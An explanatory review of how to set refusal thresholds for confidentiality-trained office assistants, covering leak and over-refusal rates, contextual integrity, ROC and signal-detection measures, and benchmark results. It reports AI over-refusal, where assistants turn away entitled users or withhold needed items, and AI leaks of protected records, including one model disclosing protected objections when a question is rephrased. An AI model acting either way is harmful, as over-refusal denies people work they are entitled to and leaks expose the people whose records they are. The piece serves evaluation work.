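# Choosing a threshold between leaks and over-refusals in assistants trained for confidentiality

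## What counts as a leak, and what counts as refusing too much?

A confidentiality-trained assistant is a language model that can read an organisation's private material and has learned to withhold some of it from some people. Firms connect such assistants to personnel records, contracts, email and meeting notes so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language. A leak occurs when the assistant discloses something to the wrong person, and an over-refusal occurs when it turns away someone entitled to an answer. The assistant scores each request by how likely it is to be forbidden, and refuses if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to more refusals, so an organisation that sets one is trading leaks against over-refusals, knowingly or not.

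Developers can teach a model to withhold information by writing the access rules into the prompt that accompanies every question. They can also adjust the model itself by fine-tuning it on example requests paired with the right decision. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) covers both methods, plus a separate verification step, for a model that must permit or deny a database question according to the asker's role. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's answers, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Lan (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used this method with only about 700 synthetic examples and substantially reduced improper disclosure while maintaining task performance.

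A scoring rule of this kind reflects a judgement about how bad a leak is compared with an unhelpful answer, and developers differ on it. The reward in *Loyal Agents* (2026) weighs task usefulness against a leakage penalty with a default weight of 0.5, so a useful enough answer can make up for a small leak. *PrivAct* (2026) instead gives a positive reward for helpfulness only when nothing sensitive has leaked.

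### The same question from two people

Suppose a payroll officer asks an office assistant what a colleague in logistics earns, because last month's payment was wrong. Later, someone on the colleague's team asks the same question. The assistant should answer the officer and refuse the teammate.

Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) tested almost exactly this case in *ACCESS DENIED INC*. They generated a mock company of 45,233 employees and gave the models two rules. Everyone may see their own record, and a person may see someone else's only if they work in human resources or supervise that employee. The model should reply with only the salary if the asker is entitled to see it, and with a fixed refusal sentence otherwise.

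Two kinds of request and two kinds of response make four outcomes.

| | The assistant refuses | The assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden request** (the teammate asks) | Correct refusal (true positive) | Leak (false negative) |
| **Permitted request** (the payroll officer asks) | Over-refusal (false positive) | Proper answer (true negative) |

The labels in brackets come from detection statistics and are easy to get backwards. The assistant has to detect forbidden requests, so "positive" means forbidden and a refusal is the alarm. A leak is therefore a missed detection, and an over-refusal is a false alarm.

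The leak rate is leaks divided by all forbidden requests, and the correct-refusal rate is one minus the leak rate. The over-refusal rate is over-refusals divided by all permitted requests. None of these rates depends on how common forbidden requests are, so an assistant with a low over-refusal rate can still wrongly refuse many people if it receives many permitted requests.

Some replies don't fit the table. If the assistant gives the payroll officer the wrong salary, it has neither refused nor leaked. Fazlija and colleagues put such replies in a separate class of errors, along with badly formatted ones. This seems right, because a firm that counted only refusals would record the wrong salary as a success.

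An assistant can withhold the salary without explicitly declining, such as by changing the subject or returning an empty message. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), which tests agents that work across a user's email, calendar and other applications, counts empty and deflecting output as refusal. The effect on the payroll officer is the same either way, so it is safer to define an over-refusal as a failure to provide the needed content.

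### Contextual integrity

The same sentence stating an employee's salary can be a proper answer to a payroll officer and a leak to a teammate. A filter that checks only whether a salary is "sensitive" cannot distinguish the two cases.

The usual account of the difference is contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, first proposed it to explain what is wrong with public surveillance, where the information is often not secret at all. On this view privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and a flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social setting. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow with five parameters, and the payroll case fills them in like this:

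- **Sender:** the firm, through its assistant.
- **Recipient:** the payroll officer.
- **Subject:** the colleague in logistics.
- **Information type:** salary.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition on which the information passes, here that the officer needs it to correct a payment.

If the recipient is a teammate instead, the flow breaks a norm; Nissenbaum gives not asking coworkers about their pay as an example. Changing the last parameter has the same effect. A payroll officer's job permits looking up salaries, but not looking up a neighbour's out of curiosity. The human-resources-or-supervisor rule would allow that request because it depends only on who is asking, not why.

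Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, separate these cases by asking whether the situation calls for the information and whether the asker is its rightful recipient. They use the example of a buyer's home address on an online marketplace. If another shopper asks for it while comparing laptops, the answer to both questions is no. A courier's employee in the same chat has a job that involves addresses, but no delivery to make. After the purchase, the address is needed for delivery, but only the delivery team should get it, not a member of the retailer's marketing team. The marketing case is the easiest to get wrong because the need is real, and in simulated conversations it drew more improper disclosures than the other two. The office equivalent is a manager from another department who truthfully explains that payroll is waiting for the number.

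Nissenbaum also rejects treating privacy as something to trade for usefulness. That view makes sense only if privacy means stopping information from moving. If privacy means appropriate flow, answering the payroll officer doesn't reduce it and refusing protects nobody, so an over-refusal is simply a loss. A trade-off remains because the assistant can't always tell the two askers apart.

Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, notes that contextual integrity has become perhaps the dominant academic theory of privacy, yet few of its users examine it critically. Earlier critics complained that it gives no determinate answers about which flows of information are appropriate, so careful analysts can look at the same facts and disagree. Diamantis adds that in court this vagueness would help the better-funded party, usually the company that wants the data.

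Inside a firm, a written access policy removes much of the vagueness. Nissenbaum accepts such simplification where the roles and types of information are limited, as in a hospital's access system. But the firm writes the policy, and its interests sometimes differ from those of the employees whose records the policy covers.

The disagreement also appears in measurements. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated office tasks, had people check its labels of what was sensitive and what was essential, and agreement ranged from 82.5% to 95%. An assistant that copied those people's judgement perfectly would still be marked wrong on roughly one label in twenty to one in six. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) identifies ambiguous context as a crucial barrier to judging disclosures well. An assistant often knows the question and the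 asker's job title but not the purpose of the request.

### Requests, items and conversations

The requests discussed so far were either wholly forbidden or wholly permitted, but many real requests are neither. Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar describe a personnel document that contains public job descriptions and performance reports from several departments. If the assistant blocks the whole document, a manager loses material that anyone may read, but if it allows the document, the manager can see reports on other people's staff.

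A single question can also involve both permitted and protected content. *Keep Security!* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) marked some content in meeting transcripts as confidential and some as content that a good answer must include. In one case, the policy protected a designer's objections to a two-sided remote control, but not the proposal itself. The model refused a direct question about the objections, but explained them in full when it was then asked what the disagreement over the remote was. The grader gave that answer five out of five for covering the permitted material and also recorded a leak. A single overall score would have hidden one of these results.

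Mixed requests call for counting by item. Fu and colleagues gave most of their simulated tasks four sensitive entries and four essential ones, and they report three figures:

- **Leakage** is the share of sensitive entries that the agent disclosed.
- **Violation** is the share of tasks in which at least one sensitive entry got out.
- **Conveyance** is the share of essential entries that reached the recipient.

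One minus the conveyance rate is roughly the over-refusal rate per item, but it can also include entries the agent failed to deliver because it never found them.

The choice of unit changes the results considerably. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the same set of answers gave a leakage rate of 11.2%, counted by entry, and a violation rate of 27.8%, counted by task. If each entry had leaked independently at that rate, about 38% of the tasks would have contained a leak, so the leaks must have been concentrated in certain tasks. When Fu and colleagues raised the number of entries of each kind from one to twelve, leakage fell while violations rose. Someone who saw only the leakage rate would think the agent had become more discreet. A firm should count tasks if any disclosure to a competitor would be a disaster, and records if the damage grows with each one exposed.

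The whole conversation is a third unit for counting leaks. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, had models draft replies that touched on a user's private facts, then had a simulated recipient ask two rounds of ordinary follow-up questions. A second model read the exchange and tried to guess the facts. When the drafting model had replaced a fact with a vaguer description, exact guesses were 11.8 percentage points more common after the whole conversation than after the first message. The rise was 8.3 points when the model had left the fact out, and 6.2 points, from a higher starting level of leakage, when it had used no protection. A vague phrase or an obvious gap prompts further questions, and a firm that scores messages one at a time will miss the leaks that follow.

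Substituting a plausible falsehood held up best in that experiment, with a rise of 3.9 points. An office assistant can hardly use this method, because a made-up salary counts as an error.

### Partial answers and silent omissions

Partial answers cause trouble because a listener can infer a fact that nobody has stated. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs of simulated shopping tasks that were identical except for the user's private circumstances. An observer saw what the merchant would see and guessed which version had produced it. The score, called the distinguishing advantage, is zero if the observer does no better than chance and one if the observer is always right.

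In one task, the user had mentioned a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the store that the customer "is going through a personal transition". A judge that checks only for disclosed items lets that pass. In episodes where the judge found no leak and the agent had been instructed to protect privacy, the observer still had an advantage of 0.29, meaning it answered correctly about 64% of the time.

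Training the agent only against mentioning private facts did not fix this. It soon stopped naming them, but the observer's advantage reached zero only when the agent stopped replying to the store's assistant altogether, which closed a channel that some tasks would need.

At the other extreme, a peer can learn something about a salary with no help from the assistant. Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, prove that no mechanism can prevent inference from facts the asker already holds, such as a job title that predicts pay. They measure an asker's advantage as

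(chance of a correct guess − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G),

where G is the number of possible values. Say there are five pay bands and the job title alone lets a peer pick the right one 60% of the time. The advantage is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.5, before the assistant has produced a word. It would be unfair to call that a leak. A fair count charges the assistant only with what its answer adds, and "above the middle of the band" adds something even though it contains no figure.

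Silent omissions distort the over-refusal rate. If the payroll officer asks for forty salaries and receives thirty-eight, with no note that two are missing, the response counts as a proper answer when scored by request but as 5% withheld when scored by item. The officer may not notice the omission, and so won't complain, until the totals fail to match. An explicit notice would alert the officer, but the same notice would tell someone who isn't entitled to the information that there is something to look for.

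Refusals can also make an agent's leakage rate look better. Goel and Gurevych score every task on whether the agent's message includes all the required items and whether it includes any prohibited ones, so an agent can fail the user and leak in the same message. They also report leakage for only the tasks the agent attempted, dividing the overall leakage rate by one minus the refusal rate. One agent leaked on 18.8% of all tasks, not far above the best agent's 13.7%, but it refused 41.9% of them. On the tasks it attempted, it leaked 32.4% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the best agent.

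### Who bears each error

A leak mainly harms the person the information is about, or the firm if the secret is its own, such as a bid price. The colleague in logistics did not take part in the exchange and may never learn of it. An over-refusal forces the user to find the answer some other way and delays the work that depends on it. It can also harm the person the information is about. If the assistant turns the payroll officer away, the colleague's pay stays wrong for longer.

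The two errors also differ in who notices them. The officer knows at once that the assistant has refused, while the teammate who has just learned a salary has little reason to report the leak. User complaints are therefore a poor guide to the balance between the errors.

Suppose a firm's assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are forbidden and 9,990 are permitted. The base rate, the share of requests that are forbidden, is one in a thousand. For simplicity, each request counts once and is either wholly forbidden or wholly permitted. A leak rate of 10% then means one leak a day, and an over-refusal rate of 1% means about 100 wrongly refused requests a day.

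## How can a ROC curve be drawn for an assistant that only answers or refuses?

A leak rate of 10% with an over-refusal rate of 1% is one operating point for an assistant. To choose a threshold, a firm also needs to know the other available points, so that it can see, for example, how many more wrong refusals it would take to halve the leaks. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these points by plotting the correct-refusal rate against the over-refusal rate as the threshold changes. Drawing it requires a score for every request, but many assistants produce only a reply.

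### From scores to a curve

A test set might have eight requests, four forbidden and four permitted, each with a score between 0 and 1. The curve starts with the threshold above every score, so the assistant refuses nothing and both rates are zero. The threshold is then lowered past one request at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. Passing a forbidden request moves the curve up by a quarter, and passing a permitted one moves it right by a quarter.

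| Score just passed | Request | Correct-refusal rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Forbidden | 25% | 0% |
| 0.91 | Forbidden | 50% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Permitted | 50% | 25% |
| 0.62 | Forbidden | 75% | 25% |
| 0.40 | Permitted | 75% | 50% |
| 0.33 | Permitted | 75% | 75% |
| 0.21 | Forbidden | 100% | 75% |
| 0.05 | Permitted | 100% | 100% |

A perfect ranking would give a curve that runs straight up the left edge and then along the top. Random scores would give roughly the diagonal. Only the order of the scores matters, so the curve stays the same if every score is halved.

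Now suppose the firm with 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them forbidden, tests its assistant at three thresholds.

| Setting | Correct-refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Leaks | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.2% | 2 a day | about 20 a day |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 1 every two days | about 200 a day |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | 1 every ten days | about 1,000 a day |

The curve flattens toward the right. Going from lenient to middle raises correct refusals by 15 points and over-refusals by 1.8, while going from middle to strict raises correct refusals by only 4 points and over-refusals by another 8.

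### The area under the curve

People often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden request scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. The eight requests above form 16 pairs of one forbidden and one permitted request. The forbidden request scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0.5.

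The area under the curve gives equal weight to every over-refusal rate, but a firm can use only a small part of that range. If straight lines join the three settings to each other and to the corners of the plot, the area is about 0.99. Roughly 0.90 of that lies to the right of the strict setting, where the assistant would refuse more than a thousand permitted requests a day. An assistant that caught no forbidden requests until its over-refusal rate reached 1%, and all of them from there on, would also have an area of 0.99, even though it would answer every forbidden request at the lenient setting's over-refusal rate.

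It is better to report the correct-refusal rate at the highest over-refusal rate the firm can tolerate, or to measure only the area under the left-hand part of the curve. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) points to a precedent in privacy research. A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and it can have good average accuracy without identifying a single training record at a realistic threshold.

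### Ability and willingness

One assistant may refuse more forbidden requests than another because it is better at telling them from permitted ones, or because it refuses more requests of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two explanations.

Picture the scores of permitted requests as a bell curve, and the scores of forbidden requests as a second one further to the right with the same spread. D-prime (d′) is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, and measures ability. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and measures willingness to refuse. Both follow from the two rates:

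d′ = z(correct-refusal rate) − z(over-refusal rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct-refusal rate) + z(over-refusal rate)]

Here z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. A higher c means fewer refusals.

For the lenient, middle and strict settings, d′ is 3.7, 3.7 and 3.6, while c falls from 1.0 to 0.2 to −0.5. The firm's assistant is therefore almost equally able to tell requests it should refuse from those it should answer at all three settings, but its willingness to answer differs.

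Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a benchmark of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The models were about equally good at telling when the tool was needed, but one had to call it more often and the other less. A firm whose assistant leaks too much should check whether the threshold is the problem, because changing it is far cheaper than getting a better model.

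### What a single point can tell

An assistant that only answers or refuses gives one point on a ROC curve. The rest of the curve can be drawn from theory by computing d′ from that point, as Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) do to summarise models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They note that their curves assume two bell curves of equal spread and were not produced by moving a threshold.

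The equal-spread assumption matters most at the ends of the curve. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials in which three language models judged facts, and found unequal spreads in all three. If the spreads were equal, the curve would be a straight line of slope 1 after a z-transform of both rates, but Cacioli's slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. If a firm has measured only the middle setting and assumes a slope of 1, it will predict a leak rate of 0.8% at 10% over-refusals, which is less than half the rate of about 1.8% it would get if the slope were 0.6.

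Asking the same question several times and counting the refusals would give a crude score, but it wouldn't separate many requests. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, generated five replies to each of 1,379 queries, and an ordinarily trained model gave five refusals or five answers on 81% of them. Cacioli found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed both ability and criterion, so it isn't a clean substitute for moving a threshold either.

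### Training a refusal token

In December 2024, Jain and colleagues proposed refusal tokens as a way to get a usable score from the model itself. A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, often a word or part of one. During fine-tuning, they put one special token before every training reply that refused and a different one before every reply that answered. The model learned to begin each reply with one of these two tokens, and the rest of the reply usually matched it. Before writing either token, the model assigns a probability to the refusal token. The operator picks a number T between 0 and 1 and has the system insert the refusal token whenever that probability exceeds T. Changing T moves the operating point without retraining.

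They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a small open model, on general chat data mixed with about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 "contrast" examples, which resemble forbidden requests but deserve an answer. The test had 1,000 queries to refuse and 379 to answer. These included unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable requests, but none that tested access to confidential records. With ordinary sampling, the model wrongly refused 13.3% of the queries it should have answered. At T = 0.1 it wrongly refused 22.8%, while correct refusals rose in all five categories, from 90.4% to 94.8% for requests beyond the model's abilities, for example. The answerable queries were deliberately close to the boundary, so the model would probably wrongly refuse a smaller share of ordinary office traffic.

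Training a separate token for each kind of refusal allows a different threshold for each. Jain and colleagues set T = 0.1 for only the two categories with the weakest refusal rates. Correct refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% in one and from 85.6% to 93.6% in the other, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. A firm could likewise train one token for pay and another for unannounced deals, and set a stricter threshold for the deals.

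The model still refused in 46 of 323 cases after the token for answering, so a firm should plot the curve from the assistant's final replies rather than its tokens. The curve may also stop short of the left edge. In a second experiment, on questions about dates and recent events, no value of T brought the over-refusal rate below about 35%. Jain and colleagues attribute this floor to refusals in the general chat data. A firm that needs an over-refusal rate near 0.2% would have to eliminate such refusals before a threshold could help.

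### A separate classifier

A firm that can't retrain its assistant can put a second model in front of it to judge each request. Chegini and colleagues get a score from such a judge by letting it generate everything up to its verdict, then reading the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word and rescaling them to add up to one. The same method would work for "permitted" and "forbidden" if the judge's input includes who is asking and its supplier exposes the probabilities.

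Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works much less well than using its word probabilities. Chegini and colleagues tried both methods on nine content-safety datasets using QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with its reasoning switched off. At a 1% false-positive rate, the word probabilities caught 30.6% of unsafe items on average, while the stated numbers caught 10.0%, and none on five of the datasets. The two methods ranked items similarly overall, but the stated numbers bunch at a few values, and a threshold can't separate items that share a value.

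A judge can only add to the assistant's refusals, so if the assistant alone refuses 0.5% of permitted requests, the combined system will refuse at least 0.5% of them at any threshold.

### The decoding settings of Privacy Filter

OpenAI's Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026) is an open model that marks personal information and credentials in text so that other software can mask them. It has eight categories, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. It has no category for salaries and no information about who will read the text, but it could still be used to remove customers' details from documents before they reach an assistant.

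The filter gives each token a probability for every label. A decoder then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text. Six adjustable settings control how readily the decoder starts, continues or ends a marked passage. When it starts and continues passages more readily, it catches more sensitive text but also masks more harmless text. At launch, OpenAI presented these settings as a way for developers to tune the operating point to their workflow.

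Six settings produce scattered points rather than a single curve, and OpenAI's card does not plot them. It reports recall, which corresponds to the correct-refusal rate, and precision, the share of marked text that was sensitive. Precision depends on how common sensitive text is, so a reader can't place these results on a ROC plot without knowing how much harmless text the test contained.

The April version of *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* and the August edition by de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) both list, as potential misuse, relying on the default operating point without validating it on the intended kind of text. Later tests support the warning. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran the released model on 32 benchmarks without further training. On one set of synthetic personal data, precision was 86% and recall was 85%. On legal questions, recall was similar,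 at 81%, but precision was only 31%. On English financial documents, recall fell to 49%. Some of this variation reflects disagreement over labels. The legal dataset counts only the questioner's own details as personal, so marking anyone else's name is an error there.

*Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026), from the competing vendor Tonic.ai, found the opposite pattern on Tonic's own documents, with precision around 80% and recall of 10% on web pages. The same default setting can therefore be strict on one firm's text and lenient on another's. Tonic also tried 30 decoding settings on four short examples. The most aggressive setting recovered 14 of the 15 sensitive items, but the filter then marked five times as much and mistook words such as "our" and "please" for names. Four examples picked to illustrate failures can't establish a curve, but they show what can happen at its high-recall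 end.

### Changing the prompt or the training mix

Most firms can change little except the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. To measure what this achieves, Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, with priorities such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, and tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests. Ten models received 850 requests each, while three leading commercial ones received only 28 to 30.

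Changing the prompts mostly changed the criterion, c. All 13 models were readier to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts, and the average c fell from 0.55 under the answering prompts to 0.30 under the refusal prompts. More explicit instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for prompts that included a rule for doubtful cases, while d′ stayed at about 2.4. d′ varied much more between models, from 1.0 to 4.1. These values are rough because another language model classified the replies as refusals or other kinds of response, and its labels matched a human rater's on only 69% of a small sample.

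The prompts covered only a narrow range of c. At a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises correct refusals from about 74% to 82% and over-refusals from about 4% to 7%. The lenient and strict settings in the running example are six times as far apart in c.

Telling the model how common forbidden cases are can have a larger effect. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models were told that either 20% or 80% of the texts were written by AI, then judged whether each one was. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. But in 24 of 72 comparisons the criterion did not move, because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both stated shares, so a firm has to test whether its prompt moves the criterion.

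Developers with access to a model's internals can also use steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Dong and colleagues used it to raise one Mistral model's rate of tool calls from 37% to 55%, but the effect on four other models was only two to five points.

Each retraining on a different mix of examples gives one new point. In Jain and colleagues' experiment without refusal tokens, adding the contrast examples cut wrong refusals from 31.8% to 18.2%, but also cut correct refusals of incomplete requests from 92.4% to 86.6%. Exploring many mixes this way takes a lot of compute, which is why they wanted an adjustable threshold.

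### Choosing among scattered points

Varying prompts, training mixes and decoding settings gives a firm scattered points, because each can change the assistant's ability a little as well as its willingness to answer. To find the settings worth keeping, the firm can plot them all, add one corner for never refusing and one for always refusing, and draw the convex hull, which follows a string stretched over the top of the points from corner to corner. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* explains that a setting below the hull cannot be best under any combination of costs and base rate. To pick a setting on the hull, the firm needs a cost ratio, which adds a sloping line to the same plot.

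The lenient, middle and strict settings all touch the string. Suppose the firm also tries a fourth prompt, which gives 85% correct refusals and 1.1% over-refusals. This prompt lies below the string, because sending a random half of requests to the lenient setting and the rest to the middle one would give 87.5% correct refusals at the same 1.1%. The firm should therefore drop it, even though neither the lenient nor the middle setting beats it on both rates. The mixture is less attractive in practice, since a teammate whom the middle setting refused could ask again and reach the lenient one.

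### Why reasoning can make tuning harder

Many current models write out their reasoning before they decide. This tends to improve accuracy, but it can make the score less useful. Chegini and colleagues tested classifiers that detected either unsafe text or answers unsupported by their source documents. They ran each classifier both with and without reasoning before the verdict.

For a Llama-3 8B model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, the reasoning mode was more accurate than the direct mode at the default threshold. It caught 76.9% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With the threshold raised so that at most 1% of safe items were flagged, the reasoning mode caught only 13.8% of unsafe items, while the direct mode caught 40.0%. When 5% false positives were allowed, the reasoning mode caught 46.0%. Reasoning also generally raised the area under the curve, so a firm that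 chose by area would have picked the worse mode for a strict limit on over-refusals.

The cause seems to be overconfidence. Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each token and recorded the score. For one harmless message, the estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%, and the average over many false positives rose in the same way. By the end, the mistakes had scores as extreme as those of the correct verdicts, so no threshold could separate them.

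*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) reports a more extreme case. Na built ResponseGuard, a classifier that screens an assistant's replies in a single step without reasoning, and compared it with a reasoning classifier trained on the same data. The reasoning classifier put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving its threshold between those values could change the verdict on at most one item in 500. At a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard's scores were spread out, and its overall accuracy was about the same. Na tested only one reasoning classifier on one family of benchmarks.

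Spread-out scores let you adjust the threshold, but they don't guarantee a good operating point. When ResponseGuard checked replies sentence by sentence as they appeared, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful replies before the end, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose that threshold to stop harmful replies early, and each extra sentence gives the classifier another chance to wrongly flag a harmless reply.

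Reasoning can also help. On a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, at a 1% false-positive rate. Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the scores from the two modes raised this to 79.2%, and that the average roughly matched or beat the better mode across their datasets for unsupported answers. Computing the score without reasoning adds little delay. Na's single-step classifier took 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about ten seconds for the one that reasoned.

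## How often do current assistants make each error, and can training reduce both?

In tests published between April and June 2026, assistants disclosed from 0.1% to more than half of the items they should have protected, and failed to share 4% to 47% of the items their tasks needed. Much of that spread comes from differences between models. Some comes from differences between the tests, because one expected assistants to infer the confidentiality rules and another gave them written rules.

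### Office tasks with unwritten rules

CI-Work, which Fu and colleagues released in April 2026, consists of 125 simulated office tasks, split evenly among messages to superiors, subordinates, peers, people elsewhere in the organisation and outsiders. In each task, the agent searches email, chats, calendars and meeting notes, then writes a message. It isn't told which entries are confidential, so it has to infer, for example, that the other side in a negotiation should not learn the firm's walk-away price. GPT-5.2 generated the office documents and also judged which entries each message disclosed.

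The table gives results for nine models. The last column is calculated from leakage and conveyance using the formula for d′, the measure of ability. This calculation treats every undelivered essential entry as an over-refusal.

| Model | Released | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% | 2.1 |
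| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% | 2.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | July 2025 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | September 2024 | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% | 1.9 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% | 2.3 |

(Fu and colleagues' results name Grok-3, but their list of tested models has Grok-4.)

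DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it delivered only 53% of what the tasks needed, and its d′ is the lowest of the nine. An assistant with GPT-4.1's d′ and a stricter threshold could match R1's leakage and still deliver about 89%, if the two bell curves have equal spread. R1 may have been bad at using the search tools, in which case its low leakage is weak evidence of discretion.

Fu and colleagues found that conveyance and leakage tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.40. The two DeepSeek models seem to account for much of this. The correlation across the nine averages in the table is 0.54, but it drops to 0.13 without those two. Among the models that could do the task, those that conveyed more leaked hardly any more.

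The comparison within one model family is better evidence of a trade-off. Of three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more and leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models leak less because they miss sensitive details in long documents, while large models put the user's instruction ahead of an unstated norm. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high reduced leakage slightly and barely changed conveyance.

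Ordinary user instructions made both errors worse. Telling GPT-5 to be thorough substantially raised its leakage. When the user also listed sources to consult without checking them for sensitive content, the violation rate nearly doubled and conveyance fell.

Leak rates also depend on the recipient. GPT-4.1 leaked 21% of sensitive entries in messages to superiors and 2% in messages to outsiders. A firm whose assistant mostly drafts reports for managers should therefore expect a leak rate above the average.

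### What a privacy prompt costs

Fu and colleagues tried two prompts to make a GPT-5 agent more careful. One gave a general instruction to withhold sensitive information, and the other asked the agent to consider the sender, the recipient and the appropriateness of each entry before acting.

| Prompt | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy prompt | 11.21% | 27.83% | 93.04% | 2.7 |
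| General instruction | 8.96% | 21.31% | 81.01% | 2.2 |
| Reasoning about each entry | 8.95% | 22.13% | 84.90% | 2.4 |

The general instruction cut leakage by 2.25 percentage points and conveyance by 12.03. Since the test has equal numbers of sensitive and essential entries, the price of protecting one sensitive item was

12.03 / 2.25 ≈ 5.3 needed items.

With 500 entries of each kind, about 60 needed entries were lost to protect about 11 sensitive ones. The ratio is rough because 11 is a small number. The reasoning prompt did better, losing about 3.6 needed entries for each sensitive one protected. In an office where needed items are ten times as common as sensitive ones, the same changes in the rates would mean losing 53 needed items for each sensitive one protected, or 36 with the reasoning prompt.

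If the prompt had only made GPT-5's threshold stricter, leaving d′ at 2.7, lowering leakage to 8.96% would have raised the share of missing items from 7.0% to about 8.8%. The share actually rose to 19.0%. The 8.8% estimate assumes equal spreads, but even with the flattest slope Cacioli measured, 0.52, the share would have reached only about 11%. The prompt therefore seems to have made GPT-5 both more cautious and worse at telling the two kinds of entry apart, whereas the prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments mostly changed caution.

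Not every missing item was withheld on purpose. Suppose the agent never found half of the items missing without the prompt, and failed to find the same number of each kind with the prompt. With those items excluded, adding the prompt would still lower d′, from about 3.0 to 2.3. But if the prompt made the agent search less, some of the apparent over-refusals are items it didn't look for. A firm that runs this comparison should log what the agent retrieved as well as what it sent.

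### When the policy is in writing

*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,852 samples across ten domains, including medicine, recruitment and finance. In each, the assistant receives a document about a person, a written privacy policy and a task, such as helping a clinic to find an appointment. A second model plays the outside party and asks for both the information it needs and information the policy forbids the assistant to share. Software searches the transcript for each protected or needed value, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

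Zheng and colleagues published results for 22 models in May 2026. These eight show the range:

| Model | Released | Protected items disclosed | Needed items not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.1% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2026 | 0.6% | 28.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 0.8% | 17.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 2026 | 1.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2025 | 11.5% | 46.3% |
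| Apertus-70B | 2025 | 42.2% | 17.7% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2025 | 51.7% | 17.7% |

The leading models withheld more than 99% of protected items. GLM-5.1 and GLM-4.7-Flash withheld them at almost the same rate, but GLM-4.7-Flash failed to share nearly four times as many needed items. GPT-OSS-20B did badly on both measures.

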